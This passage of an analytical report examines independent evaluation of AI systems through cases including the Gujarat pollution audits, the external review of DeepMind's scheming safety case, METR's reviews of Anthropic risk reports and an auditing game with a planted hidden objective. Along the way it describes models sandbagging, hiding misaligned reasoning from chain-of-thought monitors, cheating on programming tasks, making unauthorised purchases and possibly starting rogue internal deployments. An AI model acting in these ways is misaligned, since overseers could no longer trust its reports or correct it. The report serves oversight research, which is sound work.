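Given those last two numbers, a clean report was only weak evidence that a plant complied. Even if every plant the auditors reported was over the limit, they still passed 52 of every 59 violators, or 88%. A compliant plant was therefore at most 1.13 times as likely as a violator to get a clean report. A regulator who knew nothing else about a plant should have put its chance of complying at 41% before reading a clean report and 44% afterwards.

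Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water pollution and mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network to which the four researchers belong, reports a 28% fall in pollution. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state, using software that gives neither auditors nor regulators any choice.

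Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't tell how much each part contributed. They think the parts depend on each other. For example, back-checks alone would do little if plants could still choose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would bring auditors work.

It is also unclear how far the result carries over to AI. A second technician can measure the same chimney ten days later, but two competent testers may disagree about what counts as a dangerous ability. And Gujarat's regulator had power over the plants, almost 10% of which had temporarily lost their water or electricity as a penalty in the year before the experiment.

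### Drug trials and credit ratings

Medicine has much more data on whether results differ by funder, though it comes from comparing existing trials rather than from an experiment. In 2012 Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, combined 48 studies of industry funding. According to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, Cochrane found that industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely as others to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44). At that ratio, if 50 of 100 other studies reported a positive outcome, about 66 of 100 industry-funded ones would. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that industry-funded studies were also less likely to find harms. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*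 describes a 2017 update, covering 75 studies and more than 8,000 trials, with similar results.

Industry-funded trials scored no worse on risk of bias, a standard assessment of flaws in a trial's design and conduct. Part of the difference seems to have come from conclusions that the data didn't justify. A reader who checked only a trial's design and conduct would have missed that, and could make the same mistake with a technically sound AI test whose results the developer describes too favorably.

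Bias may not explain all of the gap, because companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials funded by industry alone and in 80.1% of those with mixed funding, but the same doubt applies to this finding. Among eleven studies of surgical trials, only five found an association between industry funding and positive results.

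Credit ratings allow a cleaner comparison, because two agencies can rate the same company. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia that compares an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

### Outsiders testing the same AI system

In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Epic reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. The score is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5.

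*Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collects outside tests of Epic's sepsis model. In 2021, Wong and others at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital admissions and measured a score (AUC) of 0.63. At their alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Patients with sepsis were about 1.9 times as likely to trigger an alert as patients without it. Across three outside studies with 922,754 patients, the pooled score was 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72.

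Epic need not have acted in bad faith. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model did badly partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor, although doctors often order them because they already suspect an infection. The model may also have transferred poorly to new hospitals. The outside studies had different testers and different patients from Epic's, so they can't show how much of the gap came from Epic's interest in the result. The gap varied among Epic's other models. Outsiders scored its index of patient deterioration at 0.79, almost the same as Epic's 0.80, but its end-of-life index at 0.76, compared with Epic's 0.89.

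Epic released a new version of the sepsis model in 2022 and reported 0.83 to 0.86. When Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, they measured 0.82 to 0.92, so this time their results supported the company's figures. But false alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan result, more than 100 organisations still used the original model.

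The most systematic comparison of frontier models' published scores with independent reruns is reassuring. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reran GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, on one leading model from each of eight developers. No published score differed significantly from Epoch's. GPT-5 had a published score of 85.7% and scored 84.5% in the rerun. But the comparison covers only one test, and Epoch's margin of error was wide enough to hide an exaggeration of about four to six points. Epoch also found no significant difference for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, yet Meta's former chief AI scientist later admitted that the company had "fudged" benchmark results for Llama 4, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026).

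Forlini focuses on OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's announcement first gave the model's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, as 4.2%. A few hours later the figure was 2%, and by the next day it was 4.2% again. OpenAI said that results normally vary by a few points with the exact version and test setup, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate for the available model. That may be true, but the test was internal, and two Stanford researchers complained that OpenAI hadn't published the number of questions, so outsiders couldn't tell which figure was right.

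They could do so for ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, because an outside foundation, ARC Prize, runs it. OpenAI announced a score of 99.99% for Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.9% with settings that let the model keep its private reasoning between moves, and 62.7% with the standard settings, under which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The rerun confirmed OpenAI's number and also showed how much it depended on the setup.

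### The review of DeepMind's safety case

Checking a safety case is harder than rerunning a test, because an outsider has to find the weak steps in an argument. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Google DeepMind argued that such harm would require both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which means that the model understands what it is and where it is running. It then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

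*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers examined the safety case. Each worked about one day a week for three months, which came to roughly four person-months for the group. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft of their paper near the end, but otherwise took little part. The reviewers first read the case separately, to avoid influencing one another. They then mapped ways the model could do harm, looked for defeaters (reasons an argument might fail) at every step and built three counter-arguments.

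The reviewers found the claim itself unclear. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm in the case, so they defined it as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They couldn't tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's about 185,000 employees. They also didn't know whether DeepMind had used the case to make a deployment decision or had written it only as research.

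The reviewers then disputed DeepMind's argument that, because ordinary oversight prevents human employees from causing severe harm, an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause any. They cited two accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to a sensitive system made one bad change without any stealth, and the usual controls failed to stop it.

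The CrowdStrike case seriously weakens the premise. The Knight Capital case supports the reviewers less, since the loss was under half of their own $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were also mistakes, and the reviewers didn't show that a saboteur would get past the same controls as easily. But DeepMind had supported its premise with little more than an analogy with human employees, so even one good counter-example matters.

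Two of the reviewers also judged how strongly the test results supported each claim, using words instead of likelihood ratios because they thought any numbers would be highly subjective. They found moderate support for two narrow claims: that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, and that current models don't reliably show the particular situationally aware behaviours DeepMind measured. They found only weak support for the claims that matter for deployment, that the model lacks these abilities in real use, because the awareness tests were narrow, the stealth tests overlapped, and DeepMind hadn't shown that the model wasn't sandbagging.

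The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and for releasing its tests, without which they would have had little to review. Their own verdict also deserves somewhat less weight, because they deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the developer's bias, and applied the standards of a deployment decision to what may have been a research paper. They saw none of DeepMind's confidential material, so some of the gaps may exist only in the published version. Robin Bloomfield, one of the six reviewers, also co-created Assurance 2.0, the method they used to judge the case. These caveats don't make the stealth premise any stronger. The review shows that the published argument didn't justify much confidence in its main claim, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

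### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

In November 2026 the Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study by Stephen Casper and three co-authors of what happens after an outside evaluation. They gathered 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. From 1,120 findings they selected 211 adverse ones that might point to a safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

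The study counted a fix as no response if the company made it quietly or did not credit the evaluator, so companies may have ignored far fewer than 86% of the findings. But outsiders cannot tell a quiet fix from no fix. If a laboratory publishes a trick that gets $900 out of the refund agent and the supplier stays silent, the shop has to assume that the trick still works.

The plants in Gujarat probably cleaned up because better reports would reach a regulator that could shut them down, but most AI evaluators have no such regulator behind them.

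### The case against relying on outsiders

People inside a company often know their system far better than outsiders do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes an example. Puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores, the company found that the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a long game from view. With two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The outside evaluators had been testing the model in a different configuration from the one most customers used.

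OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but it was right about the settings, and ARC Prize now publishes scores for both setups. It seems sensible for insiders to explain how the system works and for someone else to decide how to test it and report the results.

Outsiders may also lack the time and information to do good work, and *Key Institutional Considerations* warns that these limits raise doubts about the quality of their methods and the strength of their findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing evaluators inside the company with access much like an employee's. That would give them much of the information they lack, but people who work in a developer's offices and on its terms may gradually adopt its views.

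The online essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluation organisations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies. If everyone waits for evaluators to find a danger, a company can treat a report with no findings as permission to continue. This is a real risk where testing is voluntary and brief, and a reason not to accept a lack of findings in place of a safety case. But outsiders can also put the burden back on the developer, as the DeepMind review shows.

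The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' association, accepts that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims and add independent methods, but recommends them only "where appropriate". If each developer decides when an outside assessment is appropriate, the weakest claims may go unchecked.

### Paying assessors without owning them

Qualified assessors are scarce, and most of the money in the field belongs to the companies that need assessing. Brundage and colleagues want the auditing sector to grow quickly without losing quality. They propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies can't seek out lenient auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also suggest an accreditation scheme and a non-profit body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that has overseen US accounting firms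 since 2002. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain business from these proposals.

Disclosure is easy and worth having. ARC Prize, for example, has announced that five frontier AI labs sponsor it and that an academic panel will audit its testing. But disclosure only gives readers a reason to be careful. Everyone in Gujarat knew who paid the auditors, and the reports were still false. Certificates and compulsory rotation hadn't fixed the problem either, so we should expect less from accreditation and cooling-off periods unless the way assessors are hired and paid also changes.

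Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Following Gujarat's example, developers could pay a fixed fee into a common fund, which could assign the assessor. Random assignment would be harder for AI, however. In Gujarat, 34 to 42 auditing firms took part each year and all made much the same measurements, whereas an expert in biological weapons can't replace an expert in hacking.

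Back-checks need fewer people. If a second team independently rechecks each result with 20% probability, an assessor who falsifies five results has a 67% chance of at least one being rechecked (1 − 0.8^5), and one who falsifies ten has an 89% chance. Two or three competent laboratories could recheck each other's results. They would have to keep every batch they ran, and the developer would have to let the second laboratory test the same version of the system.

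## What must an outside examiner be able to inspect?

Suppose an engineer added a debugging phrase to the refund agent's payment software, so that any message containing the phrase skips the manager's check, and nobody remembered to remove it. On all other messages, the agent fails 1 time in 10,000. An honest university laboratory with its own funding sends 200 over-limit requests and sees no unapproved payment. This agent would pass that test with probability 0.98, the same as an otherwise identical agent without the phrase, because no tester will type the phrase by chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and more requests of the same kind wouldn't raise it.

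Reading the payment software's code would work much better. If a competent reader finds such a phrase nine times in ten and never reports one that isn't there, the reader is ten times as likely to find nothing when there is no phrase as when there is one. A buyer who started at even odds would then be 91% confident, after the reader found nothing, that the software has no such phrase. The laboratory could be completely independent and still have nothing useful to tell the shop about this danger, because it never saw the code.

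### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

An examiner with **black-box access** can send inputs and see outputs, much as a customer can. **Grey-box access** adds some internal information, such as the agent's standing instructions, its record of tool calls, or its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts). **White-box access** also covers the model's weights, the computations inside it as it runs, and its training records.

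| Access | Errors it can reveal in the refund agent | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The agent promises a $900 refund to a customer who keeps insisting | Payments that don't show in the replies; rare triggers; a change of model after the test |
| Grey-box | Attempted payments behind polite replies; the debugging phrase, if the examiner can read the code | Habits from training that leave no sign in the logs or the chain of thought |
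| White-box | Training examples that rewarded improper payments; abilities that appear only after further training | Differences between the model under examination and the system in use |

White-box access also lets examiners change the model. If they suspect it is deliberately doing badly on a test, they can train it further on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps. But a large model has billions of weights that nobody can understand just by looking at them, so an examiner without good tools may learn little from them.

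Black-box testing has advantages. It examines the product customers get, and an outsider can often do it without asking the developer for anything or accepting the developer's conditions.

### The auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested whether outsiders could find an objective that researchers had planted in a model. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The resulting model did whatever the documents suggested reward models would score highly, including exploiting flaws that the later training had never rewarded.

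Four teams who knew nothing about this training then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke odd behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to interpret. The fourth team had only black-box access and did not find the objective.

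The score alone is weak evidence that access matters. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there was a 1 in 4 chance that it would be the black-box team. Stronger evidence is that the training data contained documents describing the flaws the model exploited, which a team without the data could not read.

Real dangers may be harder to detect than the behaviour planted in this experiment. Staff of METR, a Californian non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI, found the auditors' success unsurprising because the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). They thought it revealed little about whether auditors would catch something rarer or more sophisticated. The experiment therefore supports the claim that auditors need deep access more strongly than the claim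 that deep access is enough.

### Inspecting the company as well as the model

Even an examiner who understood a model perfectly could miss a danger in how its developer uses it. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers, filters meant to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for contractors' conversations until April 2026. Nobody could have discovered this by testing the public product, because the filters could have been working properly there. The information came from Anthropic's own risk report.

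Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. Besides model internals and training processes, auditors might need records of safety decisions, figures on how the company uses its computers, and interviews with staff. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

- **AAL-1** is the peak of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system.
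- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3** would require auditors to take still less for granted while examining the full range of relevant systems and practices. It isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
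- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out materially significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

In the refund example, an AAL-1 auditor might test the agent and read the supplier's description of its payment software. An AAL-2 auditor might read the code and question the engineers. To reach AAL-4, an auditor would also have to establish that the supplier runs this code and isn't hiding another version. Below that level, the auditor relies partly on the supplier's honesty.

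An audit's findings can go out of date however much access the auditors had. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state the assumptions it depends on, and its findings to lapse automatically when those assumptions fail. They would combine periodic deep assessments with reviews after major releases or incidents, and with automated monitoring of parts that change quickly. Their levels are still a proposal, and auditors will have to learn from experience how many more dangers they find at AAL-2 than at AAL-1.

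### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A series of reviews by METR shows in unusual detail what an outsider can learn from a developer's private material. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first in the series and a practice run, argued that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR spent about ten weeks reviewing the report. It saw the unredacted text, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind a decision that Claude Opus 4 had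 not crossed a danger threshold.

METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not punished the model for writing about misbehaviour in its chain of thought. Such training might remove the incriminating text without removing the misbehaviour, which would falsely reassure anyone monitoring the text. Anthropic first answered that the amount of this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider with only black-box access would have had no reason to ask, and Anthropic might not have found the mistake if METR had not asked.

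METR agreed in October 2025 that the risk was low, but objected that Opus 4 might have learned to conceal simple misaligned reasoning, or to recognise tests, without writing anything that revealed this. An earlier draft of its review listed 23 issues, and the final version listed 12. Anthropic withheld some details of how it filters data and trains models, how its models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. METR considered these redactions reasonable. The only redactions that mattered to its assessment concerned the estimated increase in computing behind Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

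Even so, METR had to take a good deal on trust. It couldn't directly verify the computing estimates. It wanted to verify the checklist answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but managed only one interview before publication. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistency. METR could publish its questions but not Anthropic's answers.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered the newer Claude Opus 4.6. This time METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, another internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had more doubts about the argument. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its employees to show that the model had limited ability to act on its own. In METR's own tests, the model cheated in more than 10% of runs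 on one set of long programming tasks. METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic reported that the model was much better than its predecessors at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. In a private answer, it then told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

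Anthropic said it made four of the five cuts to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought publishing any of the passages in full would hurt Anthropic without helping readers much, but that Anthropic could safely have published some information from one of them. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the information it disclosed only in private correspondence.

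Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review. Such a veto can skew published reviews towards favourable ones. But Anthropic let METR speak publicly about the work while it was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if no review appeared. Anthropic did not use the veto, though METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about the model's training.

The next review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected its argument. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research was very low, and had again relied on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed out that AI might speed up AI research substantially,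 and dangerously, before fully automating it.

On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed only because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation suggested that the model couldn't automate any key field. METR's objections weakened the evidence for the claim but didn't show that the claim was false. METR had no particular redactions to judge this time, but it used non-public material, some of it from the previous review.

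Anthropic's August 2026 report raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view that October. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

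Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but did neither. However, it had left some examples out of the public risk report, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A redaction can be justified and still leave readers with too favourable an impression. An assessor therefore needs to tell readers both whether the developer had a good reason to hide the material and whether seeing it would make them more or less confident.

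### Internal models at four companies

Outsiders usually test public models, but developers may already be using stronger ones internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge.

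METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public version, but they had no editorial control, according to METR's posts in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR also said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers who disagree with METR can therefore challenge most of the evidence behind its conclusions.

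### When the public gets the conclusion without the evidence

METR's next large study looked at one company, Anthropic, in more depth. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up AI research there. They saw data on training and computing, test scores for unreleased models, and the company's analyses and forecasts, and they interviewed employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On an index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.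 METR gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk freely but redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In its redaction statement, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR acknowledges that the report is not transparent about its evidence and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. METR includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

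Some of the findings are easier to check than others. Outsiders can rerun benchmarks on Anthropic's public models, and Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's higher figure depends partly on unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. They can check even less of METR's finding that nothing seemed likely to block further progress over the next 12 months, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. thezvi complains about this redaction in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR is also unsure of the finding, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

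When an expert has seen the evidence but the public can't check it, the evidence can persuade readers only as far as they trust the expert. Suppose an assessor would endorse a false claim 1 time in 20, through a mistake or because the developer misled them. Even if the assessor always endorses true claims, an endorsement is only 20 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false (1/0.05). A reader who can't see the evidence therefore gets a likelihood ratio of at most 20, even if the evidence itself has a ratio of 1,000.

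This can be enough. A buyer who starts at even odds would reach 95% confidence with a likelihood ratio of 20. But METR's redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's team disagreed about it. When competent people disagree about what the evidence means, outsiders lose more by not seeing it.

METR used the same access to review another section of Anthropic's August report, and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the study. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low. It also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

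### Embedded assessors

In autumn 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI announced longer-term access for outsiders. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October, gives six METR staff much the same access as employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

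Giving up the veto clearly improves on the terms of METR's March review. Anthropic's arrangement seems better suited to following an unexpected clue from one part of the company to another, while OpenAI's brings in more organisations, which may notice different things. An agreed scope is a weakness if the danger lies outside it. When developers replace models every few months, delaying a report can matter as much as redacting it, because customers may have moved on to an unexamined model by the time the report comes out.

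It is not yet clear how narrow Anthropic's redactions will be. The acceleration study was a separate project, but it showed how much a company may want to remove after outsiders have seen its most sensitive data.

Anthropic compared its new evaluators to resident bank examiners, who work for regulators with legal powers over the bank. METR, however, is there because Anthropic agreed to let it in, and a developer can also refuse. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

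Access to the supplier's office isn't enough either, a point reflected in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An examiner could spend three months in the refund supplier's office and never open the payment software. The supplier could then truthfully advertise that an outsider had full access, but the shop would have no evidence about the debugging phrase. Readers need to know what the examiner looked at, what they did with it, and how likely that work was to expose the danger.

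A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Later in 2026, a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found vulnerabilities. Because these examiners were trying to make the safeguards fail, finding nothing would have been much stronger evidence that the safeguards worked than a tour of the monitoring system and a look at its documentation.

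### What developers can reasonably keep secret

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything an examiner sees. A detailed account of a gap in a monitoring system could help an attacker, and test materials on biological weapons could help someone build one. Training methods are valuable to competitors. Information can also leak from examiners. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information.

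Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in the acceleration study. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

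The roadmap argument is serious, because if AI-driven research is dangerous, publishing the method could make other companies dangerous too. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and the company was preparing to go public at the time. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have published any of the evidence if it had had only the safety reason or only the commercial one.

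Developers can protect their secrets without asking the public to trust them alone. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on site, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly, and giving full reports to company boards and sometimes regulators. On-site reading is a good safeguard against leaks, but the public still depends on the readers' judgement.

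A second assessor could make readers less dependent on one assessor's judgment. If two assessors each endorse 1 in 20 false claims, and their mistakes are independent, both will endorse only 1 in 400. For a reader who can't see the evidence, endorsements from both can then multiply the odds that a claim is true by at most 400, compared with at most 20 for an endorsement from one. The gain will be smaller if both assessors rely on the same misleading briefing from the company.

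When a developer redacts material, it can mark each redaction and give the reason, as Anthropic did in its sabotage reports. The assessor can then, as METR did in October 2025 and March 2026, describe the general nature of the redactions, judge the stated reasons, weigh the developer's interests against the public's, and disclose whether any redaction affected its disagreements with the report. The developer can also agree to publish the redacted evidence once it is out of date.

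The refund supplier, for instance, shouldn't publish its fraud-detection rules, because fraudsters would read them. An assessor could read them at the supplier's office and tell the shop, "We read all the payment code for the version you are buying. The supplier removed two pages about fraud detection from our report. One of those pages made us less confident that the agent would resist repeated attempts, so we lowered our rating."

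## How closely must a test resemble real use?

Even an assessor who has read all of the refund agent's payment code still has to run the agent, probably outside the shop. The test will use invented customers, a copy of the payment software and simulated money. Most of these differences from real use are harmless. The test has to match real use only in the respects that could change the behaviour the claim is about.

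A difference can change that behaviour directly, for example when the test copy lacks a tool that the real agent has. It can also reveal to the model that it is being tested, which may be enough to make it behave differently. Even a detail with no bearing on refunds, such as a customer called Test User 7, can therefore spoil the result.

### The parts of realism

Testers can check realism one part at a time. For the refund agent, the differences might look like this.

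| Part | In the test | In the shop | What the difference could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configured system | The supplier's standard instructions | The shop's own instructions, which stress keeping customers happy | Improper refunds that the shop's wording encourages |
| Inputs | Neatly typed requests | Misspelt messages, pasted emails and photos of receipts | Mistakes about the amount |
| Tools and environment | A dummy payment service that always answers | A real service that sometimes times out | Double payments when the agent tries again |
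| Users | Testers who know the refund policy | Customers who misremember what they bought | Refunds for things nobody bought |
| Adversary | One attempt at each trick | Fraudsters who keep trying and share what works | Tricks that work on the fiftieth attempt |
| Length of task | Five messages | A dispute that lasts for weeks | Early instructions that drop out of the model's view |
| Stakes | No money moves | Money moves | Conduct that depends on whether anything seems to be at risk |

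Changing one part of a test can greatly change the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which models did office work with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of these tests. OpenAI then added the instructions that users get by default, which tell the model when to stop and ask for approval, and the rate fell to 8.0%. For unauthorised transactions alone, it fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. The lower rates are the relevant ones for an ordinary user, but they would mislead a company that replaces the default instructions with its own.

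The length of a test matters because small risks add up over many steps. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 1,000 steps, and the mistakes are independent, it has a 1% chance of making at least one in a ten-step test and a 39% chance in a 500-step job. Attackers who keep trying benefit in the same way, as the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed.

### Testing the wrong thing

A test can be realistic in all these respects and still cover the wrong system. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways auditors can misjudge the risk even when their findings about what they examined are correct.

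A company may show auditors its best-behaved product, but AI developers run many versions at once, including research models, previews for partners, customised models and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. In OpenAI's office tests, without the default instructions, GPT-6 Astra had a bad outcome 3.4% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 19.7%, so a good report on Astra would not show that a shop's Luna-based agent is safe. Similarly, Anthropic's public product had its bioweapon filters on, so testing it would not have shown how the contractors' version behaved with them off.

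Auditors may also examine a configuration that no longer exists. The same model can become riskier when somebody enables a new tool, relaxes a filter or starts sending some users' requests to a different model. Sometimes the test settings are wrong from the start. OpenAI had to revise GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of tests about health, after misconfiguring the original runs.

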